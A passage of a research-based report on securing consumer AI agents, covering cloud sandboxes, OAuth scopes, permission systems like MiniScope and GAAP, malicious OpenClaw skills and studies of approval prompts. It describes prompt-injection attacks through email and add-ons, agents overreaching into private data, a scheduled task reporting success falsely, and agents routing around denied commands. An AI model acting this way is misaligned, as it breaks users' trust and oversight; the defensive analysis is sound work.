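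People who mix work and private life also face a legal risk, because Pro and Max don't come with the data-processing agreement that Anthropic offers organisations. Cornelißen therefore advises people in the EU to remove customer lists, job applications and anything else containing other people's personal data from their connected folders. A self-employed therapist could easily miss this risk, because a folder connected in September looks the same in November.

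The remedies take no technical skill. Users can connect one narrow folder, check one setting and delete sessions that involved sensitive files. But they have to know that a finished session still holds copies of the files it fetched, which few people would guess. Anthropic could delete those copies when the session ends unless the user asked to keep them.

Memory also outlasts the sandbox. Since August, Cowork tasks in the cloud have shared Claude's memory with ordinary chats, which local sessions don't do. Details from a task can therefore turn up in a later conversation, and an instruction planted by an attacker could conceivably survive the same way. AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* lists the absence of memory at launch among the safety measures for OpenAI's agent. Cowork users can turn memory off for a task, but only before they send the first message.

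### Depending on the vendor

On 12 June, Anthropic suspended access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and began restoring it on 1 July. People who relied on either model had to change their plans. A local version of Cowork would not have helped them, because the models ran on Anthropic's servers either way.

Running the agent in the cloud makes users more dependent on the vendor. The vendor now controls where the work happens and stores the results, and the October change showed that it can withdraw an option people had chosen. But it can also fix a security flaw for everybody at once. For a non-expert user, the added dependence is probably worth the better security, since the likely alternative is software that they forget to update, but it is not worth it for someone whose main worry is the vendor itself.

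The user's Claude account also becomes more valuable to a thief. It holds past sessions and their files, and the user can control a session started on the desktop from the web or a phone. An intruder could presumably do the same and reach the connected folders while the desktop app is open. Organisations can require a trusted device and a recent sign-in for cloud sessions. Individual users should at least protect the account as carefully as their email.

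Scheduled tasks add a different kind of risk because they can now run when all of the user's devices are off. Anthropic advises users to start with low-risk jobs, avoid sensitive data and actions that are hard to undo, and check the results after each run. But its own July announcement suggested a bolder use, in which Claude starts at six in the morning, works through email threads and call transcripts, and prepares a briefing for a client meeting. Such material is often confidential, and some of it comes from strangers.

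Still, the example includes a good safeguard. Claude drafts the follow-up email but doesn't send it, so a person reads it first. For unattended work, leaving drafts for the user to send is a better default than warning the user to be careful, but it doesn't help if an injected instruction makes the agent send data some other way.

### OpenAI's remote browsers

OpenAI ran its consumer agent in the cloud from the beginning. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says that ChatGPT agent combines a remote browser with a terminal that has limited network access. The agent looks at screenshots of the browser, then clicks and types.

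When a site requires a login, the agent pauses and the user takes over the remote browser to enter the password. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* says the system captures no screenshots during this time. The browser keeps its cookies afterwards, so it may still be signed in next time. OpenAI keeps the agent's screenshots until the user deletes the chat, and may then take up to 90 days to erase them.

A remote browser starts empty and is signed in only to the sites where the user has logged in through it. For non-expert users, this is a clear advantage over an agent that works in their own Chrome. They don't have to remember to restrict anything, and each login is a decision they can understand.

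The advantage shrinks with use as saved logins accumulate. Notebookcheck warns that a cookie can open an account without the password or the second factor. These cookies are stored on a machine the user can't see, so both vendors' designs depend on users to clear them, by deleting old sessions in Cowork and by signing out of sites or clearing the browser's data in ChatGPT.

OpenAI gave users little control over what its agent did once it was signed in. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried ChatGPT agent in late May and early June 2026 and found no way to set permissions for its remote browser. The agent opened Gmail freely in that browser, although ChatGPT needed the user's permission to open it elsewhere. OpenAI says that the agent asks for confirmation before high-impact actions and requires the user to watch it on certain sites. Both accounts can be true,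 because OpenAI can build in checks that users cannot adjust. But reading an inbox may not count as high-impact, even though it is a large part of what an attacker needs to steal a password-reset code.

The company was stricter with its newer agent, ChatGPT Work. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the cloud browser at first opened only public pages, and the task stopped if a site required a login or a payment. This protected non-expert users from nearly all the harm an agent could do in a signed-in browser without requiring them to know anything, but it also prevented the agent from doing many of the tasks they wanted done.

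OpenAI dropped the restriction on logins in late August. *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* (Voorhees, 2026) describes the checks that came with the change. A second model looks for signs of phishing before the user signs in, and the password goes to the cloud browser without passing through the model. By default, the agent asks before it uses a site, and it needs separate confirmation for consequential actions. This is considerably more control than Michael and Roesner found in the older agent a few months earlier.

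Voorhees had mixed results with the feature. It didn't work at all in Safari on his Mac, some sites blocked the login, and on others the controls froze. He did better on an iPhone, and once he had signed in there he could use the same logins from his Mac. Such faults can make users less safe, because someone who can't get the isolated browser to work may well give the job to an agent in their ordinary browser, where they are already signed in to their accounts.

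### Incidents

Cases that clearly involve a cloud-run consumer agent are hard to identify because victims seldom know or mention where the agent was running. *Claude Cowork新任務改在雲端，本機檔案仍需桌面程式* (林, 2026) relays a mild one. In September, Adam Argaman, founder of the software company Outloop, found that a scheduled Claude task had reported success without producing the expected file. His tasks depended on folders and tools on his Mac. Nothing was lost, but someone who trusted the report and didn't look for the file could have gone weeks without noticing.

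Baude's lost lecture notes might be a more serious example. The product he used is still unknown, but if it was Cowork on an individual plan, the task probably ran on Anthropic's servers and reached his notes through the desktop app, because Anthropic had removed the local option four weeks before the accident.

Michael and Roesner also cite a September story in The Guardian about Meta's agent Muse. According to the headline, it gave out a user's home address without permission, and a buyer turned up at his house. A sandbox would have been the wrong protection wherever Muse was running, because the agent evidently had both the address and a way to pass it on. It needed better judgement or narrower permissions.

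### When an institution does the isolating

OpenClaw has no vendor to host it for everybody, but an institution can host it for its members. United Nations University's *Multi-User OpenClaw* describes one such service. People sign in with a work, Google, Microsoft or GitHub account and get their own workspace in about a minute. They don't have to install anything or use a command line.

The university gives each user a separate container with its own storage and secrets. OpenClaw by default puts all conversations into a single context, so if everyone shared one copy, one person's files and keys would be visible to others. The container has no administrator rights, its system files are read-only, and it can connect only to approved services. If anyone alters the security settings, the platform detects the change and restores them.

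This is close to what the hardening guides recommend, except that one competent team does the work for everybody. It is also cheap. The university reports 300 to 400 registered users and running costs below $450 a month, or at most $1.50 per user each month. Most workspaces are off at any given moment because the platform shuts them down after 30 minutes without use. The platform also offers models that run on the university's own hardware, so files don't have to go to an outside AI company unless the user adds a key for one.

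The university says that the worst case is a workspace full of bad files, which it can delete and replace in a minute. That is true for someone who uploads a few documents and asks for a summary, but too optimistic for people who connect Slack, Telegram or GitHub, as the service encourages them to do. Replacing the workspace won't undo a message the agent has sent or a change it has made to a project. The university relies on its own 93 automated tests to check that users stay separated, and it advises stronger isolation for anyone hosting users who don't trust one another.

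That last condition limits who can benefit. An employer or a university already knows its users and has staff to run the service. A family could not realistically set it up. A company offering it to the public would be hosting the strangers the university has in mind.

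## Email, accounts and add-ons that isolation leaves open

Even a perfectly sandboxed agent can email the wrong person if it is connected to a mailbox. Isolation determines where an agent's code runs and which files and networks it can reach. It doesn't limit the agent's authority, which is what the agent may do in the user's name, such as sending mail, moving a meeting or sharing a document. A message that Claude sends through its Gmail connector goes from Anthropic's servers to Google's, so a virtual machine on the user's computer can't stop it.

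### What the user hands over by signing in

Connecting an account is easy. According to Engadget's *How to let Claude send emails for you*, it takes a few minutes: the user finds Gmail in a list, signs in with a Google account and grants permissions. The last step uses OAuth, a standard that lets one service act in another without learning the user's password. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, describe roughly this sequence:

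1. The app sends the user to Google's own sign-in page, with a list of the permissions it wants. Each permission is a scope, a named set of actions that Google has defined.
2. The user signs in and agrees.
3. Google gives the app an access token, a string of characters that carries those scopes.
4. The app attaches the token to every request, and Google carries out any request the scopes cover.

The token is a scoped credential, so everyone who uses a connector already follows part of the standard advice. How much that protects them depends on the scopes. Such a token works for anyone who holds it (Cao, 2024), so the scopes also limit what a thief can do with a stolen one.

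*Beyond OAuth* (2026) points out that an OAuth scope covers a type of action without its details, so it can permit sending email but can't limit that permission to one specific email to one specific person. Google can't distinguish the message the user wanted from one that a prompt injection produced, because the same token allows both.

The scopes are coarse in other ways too. These are some of the ones Google defines for Gmail:

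| Scope | What it allows | What the user may not expect |
|---|---|---|
| `gmail.metadata` | Seeing labels and headers, but not the text of messages | It covers every message in the account |
| `gmail.readonly` | Viewing messages and settings | It includes password-reset emails |
| `gmail.compose` | Managing drafts and sending | An app that only writes drafts can also send |
| `gmail.modify` | Reading, composing and sending | An app that only files messages under labels can also send |
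| Full access | All of this, plus permanent deletion | Deleted messages can bypass the Trash |

Google has one permission scope for reading email alone and another for sending alone, but the scopes that allow drafting or filing also allow sending. This is why users are often offered "read and send email" as a single choice. A draft-only rule makes unattended work much safer, but the vendor's software has to enforce it, because Google's permissions would still allow the agent to send.

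Google did handle deletion well. An agent with `gmail.modify` can't permanently delete mail, so if it clears out an inbox, the user can recover the messages from the Trash. This protects even users who don't know what a scope is.

### Finding a flight confirmation

Suppose someone asks Claude, "What time is my flight on Friday?" The agent only has to search for the airline's email and read one message. But the connector's tools, listed on Anthropic's *Gmail* page, also include sending, replying, forwarding and creating filters.

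To find a flight's departure time, an agent only needs to read the airline's messages from the last few months, and only until it has answered the question. None of the scopes on Google's list restricts reading by sender or date. `gmail.metadata` is probably too narrow because it excludes the body of the email, where the departure time usually appears. That leaves `gmail.readonly`, which lets the agent read the whole mailbox. Google also has a permission for add-ons that work on the message the user has open, but the user would then have to find the confirmation without the agent's help.

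Read-only access would still be an improvement, because a hidden instruction to forward the latest bank statement would fail. But the agent might be able to send data out another way, such as by putting the account number into a web address and opening the page.

Email filters deserve more attention because a filter that moved a bank's warnings to the Trash would keep working after the user disconnected Claude, and few people look at their list of filters.

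For a single question, the user can search the mailbox and paste the confirmation into the chat instead of granting the assistant access. That takes about a minute and reveals only one message. It doesn't work for someone who wants an assistant to watch for gate changes.

### Why users can't narrow the grant themselves

Google decides which scopes exist, and the vendor decides which ones to request. The user can mostly just accept or decline. Cao's example is Zoom, which only needs to create calendar events and edit the ones it created. Google's calendar scopes had no option that narrow, so Zoom asked to view and edit all calendar events.

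Vendors also ask for more than they need. Zhu and colleagues compared the permissions that ChatGPT's and Claude's connectors requested with the smallest set that would support their advertised features. They counted methods, the individual operations a service offers to apps, and found six connectors with too many:

| Connector | Methods the permissions allowed | Methods the smallest set allowed |
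|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Gmail | 50 | 32 |
| ChatGPT, Google Calendar | 12 | 5 |
| ChatGPT, Notion | 32 | 13 |
| ChatGPT, Dropbox | 44 | 25 |
| Claude, Google Drive | 45 | 27 |
| Claude, Notion | 32 | 29 |

ChatGPT's Gmail and Calendar connectors were advertised as read-only, but their permissions allowed ChatGPT to change and delete emails and events. Even a careful user who read the description would have been misled about what the connectors could do.

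The figures date from December 2025, and connectors change. Claude's Gmail connector had no excess permissions in that test. At the time, it could search and summarise mail, but Tom's Guide's *Claude can now send Gmail emails* reports that an update now lets it send, reply to and forward emails. An older description from Anthropic still calls the connector read-only.

Turning off individual tools is one useful control for Claude users. Michael and Roesner found that each tool can be set to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". Blocking the tools for sending, replying, forwarding and creating filters makes the connector much closer to read-only, and the tools' names are plain enough for most people to understand. However, Anthropic enforces the block, so it would not limit what someone could do with a stolen token.

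The "Needs approval" setting does not always make Claude ask first. With it on, Michael and Roesner saw Claude create an email draft without asking, and Claude later explained that it had inferred permission from their request. Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* says that Claude asks before sending by default, except in Auto mode, where an automated check decides whether to involve the user and "can miss risky actions".

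A vendor could spare users all this by starting with a connector that requests only `gmail.readonly`. The first time someone wanted to send a message, the app could return them to Google's sign-in page for the extra permission, so they would make the decision when it meant something to them. A few features, such as filing messages, would be unavailable until then, and the user would have to sign in twice.

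Withdrawing access is easier than narrowing it. Users can disconnect Claude from Gmail in the Claude app or in their Google account settings. Folder access is harder to withdraw. Michael and Roesner found no way within Cowork to remove a folder permission from a session that already had it. New sessions started without the permission, but an old session still had it when reopened.

### Working out the permission from the task

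MiniScope, the system Zhu and colleagues built, works out the permissions for each task so that neither the user nor the vendor has to choose them in advance. It stands between the agent and the user's accounts:

1. MiniScope reads each service's public documentation to learn which scopes allow which methods. If one scope allows everything another does and more, it ranks the first as broader.
2. The agent submits a plan, which for the flight question would be to list some messages and read one.
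3. MiniScope finds the set of scopes with the lowest total cost, on the condition that at least one scope in the set allows each planned call. The cost of a scope is the number of methods it allows.
4. If the user hasn't already granted those scopes, MiniScope asks. The choices are to allow always, once or for this session, or to refuse.
5. It checks every call the agent makes against what the user granted. It also keeps the real login tokens to itself, so the agent can't go around it.

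An agent checking flight times should get read-only access to Gmail. If the airline's email contained an instruction to delete something, the agent would need broader access to follow it, and the user would see a permission request that had nothing to do with flight times.

That is a good moment to involve a non-expert, but the example in the MiniScope paper is harder. The user asks the agent to reply to an email, and the email contains an instruction to delete it afterwards. MiniScope then asks for permission to send and delete. The user expects a request to send, so they have to notice the word "delete" and realise that it doesn't belong there.

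Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on synthetic requests for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Dropbox, and it added 1–6% to the running time. When they had leading commercial models choose the scopes instead, the models found the smallest set only 70–83% of the time. They also simulated three months of Gmail use, in which 18–60% of requests led to a question, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. No real people took part, so we don't know whether anyone would read the questions.

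There may be no single narrowest permission. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that when several of Google's scopes would each authorise a method, Google leaves the choice to the developer, and that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether MiniScope's answer is the only one. MiniScope chooses between scopes by counting the methods each allows, which is a crude measure of danger. A permission to send email allows very few methods, but it could easily do more harm than one that allows a dozen methods for viewing labels. Zhu and colleagues designed MiniScope so that others can replace this measure.

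MiniScope can't restrict access more finely than the scopes themselves allow. Once it has granted read access for the flight question, an injected instruction can make the agent read the bank statements too. PAuth, the system described in *Beyond OAuth*, is meant to prevent this by deriving permission for the specific action, including details such as the recipient, from the user's task. In the paper's tests, it allowed every legitimate task and blocked every malicious call, both on a standard set of simulated attacks and in an OpenClaw installation. If those results hold up in ordinary use, PAuth comes much closer than MiniScope to what the flight question requires.

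### Following the data

An alternative is to control where private information goes and worry less about which tools the agent uses. Stanley, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data*, built a system called GAAP that does this. Their example is an agent that checks the user in for a flight:

1. The user asks the agent to check them in. GAAP keeps details such as the date of birth in its own database and tells the agent only what each item is called.
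2. The agent writes a plan that refers to the items by name. GAAP runs the plan, fills in the real values and labels everything that contains or derives from them.
3. Before anything leaves, GAAP looks up whether the user has allowed this item to go to this recipient. If there is no answer on file, it asks, and it remembers the reply.
4. GAAP records that the airline now has the passport number. If the user later wants to email the airline's confirmation to a friend, GAAP knows that the number may be in it and checks again.

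The labels don't depend on the model's judgement, so GAAP can stop an attack without detecting it. Stanley and colleagues tried seven attacks on each of 20 tasks, and GAAP blocked them all. Every attack worked on at least some tasks against an unprotected agent, and five of the seven worked against an agent whose actions a second model reviewed.

The questions are also easier to answer than most security prompts. Anybody can understand a question about whether a particular file may go to a particular email address. But the questions can be this specific only if someone has written a short description of each service for GAAP. Without one, users might have to say whether they want to share all their files with everyone they can email, which nobody could sensibly answer. The authors hope volunteers will write and check the descriptions.

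GAAP averaged 1.5 questions per task across 100 tasks, compared with 3.8 when it didn't save earlier answers. On two standard sets of tasks, it cost 2.9 times as much as the unprotected agent and took 6.7 times as long, an average of 188 seconds instead of 28. It completed up to 10% fewer tasks. Many people would accept a three-minute wait for a flight check-in, though probably not for every small request.

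GAAP protects only confidentiality. An injected instruction could still make the agent cancel a flight or empty a folder, as long as no private data went to the wrong place. Users also have to keep private details out of their requests, for example by writing "given my age" instead of stating their age. This is an odd habit to expect of non-experts, and anyone who forgets loses the protection for that detail. The GAAP paper suggests that software could remove private details from requests automatically.

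The perfect score also depends on good permission choices. Stanley and colleagues mostly supplied the permissions in advance, so the test shows that GAAP enforces the user's decisions, but not that it protects someone who clicks "allow" every time.

### Predicting what the user would allow

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, studied how people make these decisions. They recruited 205 people in the United States to train an imaginary assistant. For each piece of data a tool requested, participants chose to share it always, share it this once, withhold it this once or never share it. Some requests were for data the tool didn't need, and the researchers warned participants that this could happen.

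Participants chose "always share" for 55.6% of requests about entertainment but only 22.2% of those about finance. They were also less willing to let an assistant fetch travel documents from cloud storage automatically than to let it use a calendar. Older participants gave fewer standing permissions, and frequent AI users gave more. Fewer people gave the assistant any standing permission to share when it had asked for something unnecessary.

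All but 3% of participants shared data that the task didn't require, and nobody got every decision right. They were more careful with sensitive items, sometimes too careful, and withheld Social Security numbers 46.3% of the time. When participants wrongly believed that a tool needed something, they shared it in 78% of cases, so an agent that confidently asks for data it doesn't need will usually get it.

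Wu and colleagues then built a predictor to answer on the user's behalf. It combines a language model, which sees the user's background and past decisions, with the method that streaming services use to recommend films, which looks at what similar people chose. Its performance improved with experience:

| Past requests it had seen from the user | Correct predictions | Share of refusals it wrongly turned into permission |
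|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9% | 30.6% |
| 1–4 | 77.7% | 25.4% |
| 4–16 | 85.1% | 15.2% |

About 69% of the decisions in the data were permissions, so a program that approved everything would have scored slightly higher than the first figure. It would also have overridden every refusal, which is why accuracy is the wrong measure here. Wrongly withholding a date of birth leads to a failed booking and another try, but nobody can take back a Social Security number sent to the wrong company.

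Even the best version would share about one in seven of the items its user wanted to withhold. That seems acceptable for hobbies and fitness goals, which it predicted perfectly, but not for payment details, where it was right 59.1% of the time. For travel itineraries, which matter for the flight, its accuracy was 75.9%. The test also left out every decision where the participant asked to be consulted again, and those were presumably the difficult ones.

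When set to answer only when it is confident, the predictor was right 94.4% of the time, but it covered only about a quarter of requests and left the rest to the user. It also learns to copy people's decisions, and most of those people overshared, so a predictor that matched its user perfectly would overshare just as much.

This accuracy is too low for a system that decides alone about anything sensitive. A predictor with this accuracy could still cut down the harmless questions, so that users have more patience for the few that matter. Stanley and colleagues mention adding such a predictor to GAAP, but acknowledge that GAAP would then lose its guarantee.

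### Add-ons

Installing an add-on also grants authority, although it rarely looks that way. OpenClaw's add-ons, called skills, are folders of written instructions that teach the agent a job, sometimes with programs included. Users see no sign-in page or list of permissions when they install one, and even a skill for tracking parcels gets access to everything the agent can reach.

Attackers quickly began publishing malicious add-ons. In early February 2026, the security company Koi Security checked all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public marketplace, and found 341 malicious ones, or about 12%. It attributed 335 of them to a single campaign. The count covers listings, not installations, so it doesn't show how many people were harmed.

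The campaign's method suited non-expert victims. The skills looked useful, and their professional-looking instructions told the user to install something else first. On a Mac, this meant pasting in a terminal command that installed a password-stealing program. People who have set up OpenClaw from a video have already pasted plenty of commands they didn't understand, so another would hardly seem unusual.

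Within days, OpenClaw began screening the skills on ClawHub with VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service owned by Google. Skills judged malicious are blocked, suspicious ones carry a warning, and the rest are scanned again every day. Users can also report a skill. The scans require nothing from the user, which is a big improvement on Lucktemberg's advice to read every line of the source code. But OpenClaw warned that they wouldn't catch everything. A skill can contain no virus and still do harm through plain English, for example by telling the agent to include the contents of a settings file in its next message.

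Vendors' own directories are more selective. Anthropic reviews connectors before it lists them. Google also requires an app to pass verification before it can read a Gmail account, and to undergo a security assessment if it stores the mail on a server. An anonymous attacker could not easily get hundreds of fake connectors through both companies' checks. Any that got through could still do only what their scopes allow, whereas a malicious skill can start with access to the whole computer.

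Review is much better at keeping out criminals than at limiting permissions. All six over-broad connectors that Zhu and colleagues found came from ChatGPT and Claude. Wu and colleagues also cite earlier research in which third-party tools for AI assistants often collected more data than they needed, including kinds the platforms had banned. A non-expert can reasonably treat a listing in a vendor's directory as evidence that an add-on is genuine, but not that its permissions are limited to what it needs.

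For people who can't judge add-ons, the safest default would be for the agent to install only reviewed ones, as phones do with apps. OpenClaw's hobbyists would object, but they could have a switch to turn the restriction off. The switch would have to be placed where a skill's instructions couldn't easily lead a beginner to use it.

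## Asking the user to approve each action

Most vendors use approval prompts to catch harmful actions that an agent's permissions allow. With an approval prompt, the user must allow or deny one action before it runs. The user doesn't have to install or configure anything, but does have to make good decisions, sometimes dozens of times a day.

### Clicking "allow" without approving

An approval is meaningful if the user sees the action, understands what it will do, and would refuse it if it were bad. The vendor's records show the same click on "allow" whether or not these conditions are met.

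Suppose an agent asks three users for approval to delete a folder named "temp". The first approves without reading the request. The second reads `rm -r ~/Desktop/temp`, doesn't know what `rm` does, and approves anyway. The third reads "Permanently delete the folder 'temp' and the 212 photos in it", assumes the agent knows what it is doing, and approves. Clearer wording would help only the second user.

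*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if people approve everything as a formality, an agent is more autonomous in practice than its settings suggest. The paper proposes measuring how long people take to approve actions, how often they refuse or change them, and whether they catch bad actions planted as tests, which the system blocks before they can do any damage. Planted actions are the best of these tests because users should always refuse them, whereas fast approvals and few refusals may be reasonable if the agent is behaving well.

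Reports of damaged files suggest that people often don't see or don't understand what they approve. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. The user's review of actions was a factor in 105 of them. In 80, the agent was running on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information for anyone to judge the action (some reports fall into both groups). For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine but permits whatever code is in that script. Non-experts can't check the script by reading it, as a programmer could, so even careful ones can't make an informed decision.

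### A simulated day with seven unwanted actions

Yan tested approval prompts on people much like the non-expert users of consumer agents. In August 2026 Yan recruited adults in the United States through UserTesting, an online research service, and excluded anyone who worked in the software industry. Each of the 113 people in the final sample supervised an AI assistant through the same simulated day, in which it sorted their inbox and calendar, got them to the airport and finished their trip plans.

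The assistant took or proposed 18 actions, 11 of which were necessary for the day's tasks. The other seven were overreach, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. No attacker was involved. Participants saw a plain description of each action, with details such as the recipient or the amount. They saw the tool's technical name only if they clicked an icon.

Yan compared three designs. One group decided whether to allow each action. For the second group, a model had reviewed each action in advance and either allowed it or referred it to the user. The third group set rules before the day began, choosing "Do it automatically", "Ask me first" or "Never" separately for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

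| Design | People | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked | Average time spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| Automated review | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| The user's own rules | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds, including setting the rules |

The automated reviewer allowed eight actions, all of them necessary, and referred the other ten to the user, including all seven overreach actions. Every failure in that group therefore happened because a person clicked "Allow" on an overreach action, which occurred 142 times out of 308.

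If the system had blocked those ten actions instead of asking about them, it would have stopped all the overreach, but also the ride to the airport, the deletion of a duplicate itinerary and the removal of a promotional email. Missing the ride would have been a nuisance, although the user could have booked it themselves. The reviewer's perfect record covers only seven actions, since everyone in the group got the same decisions.

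#### Rules that sent the decision back

Participants who set rules in advance chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "automatically" for 10. They therefore still made most decisions during the day, while an agent was waiting for an answer, although setting rules in advance ought to help by letting people think about what they want beforehand. The 35 people in this group faced 245 overreach actions. Their "never" rules blocked 31, and they refused another 66 when asked. They approved 133, and the remaining 15 ran automatically.

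An "ask me first" rule doesn't block an action unless the user refuses it. The clearest example is access to private information, which none of the day's tasks required. A "never" rule would have stopped two overreach actions without interfering with any task. Yet 23 of the 35 people chose to be asked, and they then approved about 70% of the requests to read their bank transactions or private messages. When they set the rule, they couldn't have known that no task would need this access.

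People who set their own rules allowed 66.8% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40.3% among people asked to approve every action. The reason is unclear. Selection probably explains part of the gap, because the most cautious people had already chosen "never" and didn't get those prompts. It can't explain all of it, since the 39.6% in the table also counts automatic blocks and is still 20 points lower. Perhaps people who have just written safety rules feel that the checking is done, but Yan did not test this.

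#### What people allowed

Some of the overreach was harmless. The assistant offered to call the airport to confirm the flight, and 30 of the 34 people who were asked to approve each action allowed it. Many of them would presumably have welcomed the call. Excluding that call, the group blocked about 68% of the overreach.

Approving the remaining actions is harder to excuse. Twelve of the 34 let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet unrelated to the trip, even though the prompt used the words "permanently delete". Twelve also let it read their private messages. These people had read or could read a plain description of each action, so they probably lacked the last part of meaningful approval, the willingness to refuse.

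People also approved actions they had recently said they would never allow. Before the simulated day, participants answered eight questions about what an assistant should do on its own. In the rules group, 56 of the overreach prompts matched an action the same person had answered "never" to, and people approved 24 of them. They may have changed their minds once they saw the details. Either way, participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, so that feeling is a poor measure of how well a design protects them.

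The study was limited to a single scripted simulation that took about 11 minutes, with no real money or files at stake. People might be more careful with their own bank account, or less careful after months of prompts. Assignment was also only partly random. Yan randomly assigned the first round of participants to the three groups, then recruited 19 of the rules group's 35 members in a second round for that group alone. Among first-round participants, the gap between the rules and approval of every action was slightly larger, at 25 points, so the later recruits don't explain the gap. The difference between approval of every action and automated review is small enough that it may well be due to chance.

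### One dangerous command in a coding session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which people did far worse. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. They worked in a test environment with ordinary permission prompts, and partway through each session the text of one prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. The command did not run even if the tester approved it.

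The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic also tried the commands on auto mode, its automated review, in which a classifier checks actions in the user's place. The classifier stopped 937, or 89%. The company reports that 800 commands were stopped only by the classifier and 6 only by people. The other figures follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
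|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. That is less than one percentage point more than the classifier would have stopped alone. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands the classifier missed, about 5%, which is well below their overall rate, so these commands seem to have been hard for people to catch too.

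People may be a poor backup even if they see only the few actions a classifier is unsure about. The testers had no such filter and saw the dangerous command among many ordinary ones, but Yan's second group had almost exactly this arrangement. Seven of their ten prompts were overreach, and they still approved nearly half of the overreach.

Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, nevertheless accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps doesn't produce safe behaviour. He also points out that the classifier missed 11% of the commands.

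Anthropic describes the testers as developers in its chart, so most of them could presumably have understood the command if they had read it. Non-expert users would be less likely to recognise the danger. They might be safer refusing everything unfamiliar, but then the agent would get very little done.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue means that people pay less attention to each prompt as they see more of them. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change. Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared, so people who reached 50 prompts may have been hastier from the start.

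*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found a similar pattern in ordinary work, when it followed people who review code written by AI agents. Among reviewers whose approval rate changed by at least five percentage points, 65% began approving more. Their comments suggested that they were examining the code less closely, and had not simply learned that the agents deserved more trust.

According to Anthropic, users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, though an earlier post put the figure at 93%. These figures are weaker evidence of fatigue than they look, because a careful reviewer would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% of the proposed actions were fine. Anthropic acknowledges that most proposed actions probably are fine. The experiment is much better evidence, since everyone in it should have refused the planted command.

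Claude Code users treat plans very differently, rejecting 39% of those that Claude presents for approval. They probably reject most of them because they want something done another way rather than because they have spotted a danger. Still, the rate suggests that people read a request when they have an opinion about the answer, as most users do about their holiday plans but few do about a shell command.

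Many people also respond to a prompt by turning off later ones. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 agent users said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 said they clicked "Always Allow" simply to dismiss them. With the ordinary prompts in that study, one such click gave a tool unrestricted permission from then on. The study also tested an alternative, Conleash, which limited each "Always Allow" to a specific boundary, so clicking it impatiently did less damage. The sample was tiny, but Anthropic's usage data shows a similar pattern. In that data, 62% of Claude Code users had either run it without permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks turned off.

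*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval can reflect habit, pressure to deliver or fatigue, and not necessarily growing trust. A system that learns permissions from a user's past choices, as the predictor built by Wu and colleagues does, will treat approvals given out of fatigue as the user's preferences.

Refusing an action doesn't always stop the agent from pursuing it another way, either. One practitioner in the same study denied several requests, saw the agent continue by another route, and could not tell whether it was still staying within the limit they had tried to set. Zhong and colleagues describe how an agent that may not use `rm` can delete the same file with a line of Python. A non-expert who clicks "Deny" on a deletion probably means "leave my files alone", but the program may treat the answer as a refusal of only that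 command.

### Why people caught 60% in one test and 14% in the other

Yan's participants, who had to approve or deny every action, blocked about 60% of the bad ones, while Anthropic's testers blocked about 14%. A third result comes from a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. About 34% of the commands are threats. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, published on scalex.dev by the game's creator, covers more than 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions.

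The average player missed one threat in three. Players missed only 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, but 35% of those that went beyond the task, for instance by opening files of stored passwords and keys. They most often missed `npm run analyze`, approving it 64.7% of the time. It looks routine, but it runs whatever command the project's settings file specifies. The game showed the malicious contents of that file in a log just above the prompt.

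Players also refused many harmless commands. They blocked `rm -rf dist/` 45% of the time, although it only deletes files that a programmer can generate again. It looks almost the same as the command that deleted the "temp" folder. The danger depends on what is in the folder, and players can't tell that from either command.

The game is not an academic study. Its players chose to take part, knew that threats were coming and had to hurry, and some surely played more than once. It became popular through Hacker News, a site for programmers, so it probably says little about how non-experts would do. It does help to separate some of the possible explanations for the gap:

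| Test | What people saw | How common bad actions were | What people were trying to do | Bad actions caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan, approval of every action | Plain descriptions | 7 of 18 | Supervise an assistant | 59.6% |
| scalex.dev | Commands | About 34% | Spot threats quickly | About two thirds |
| Anthropic | Commands | One per session | Get through a coding session | 13.6% |

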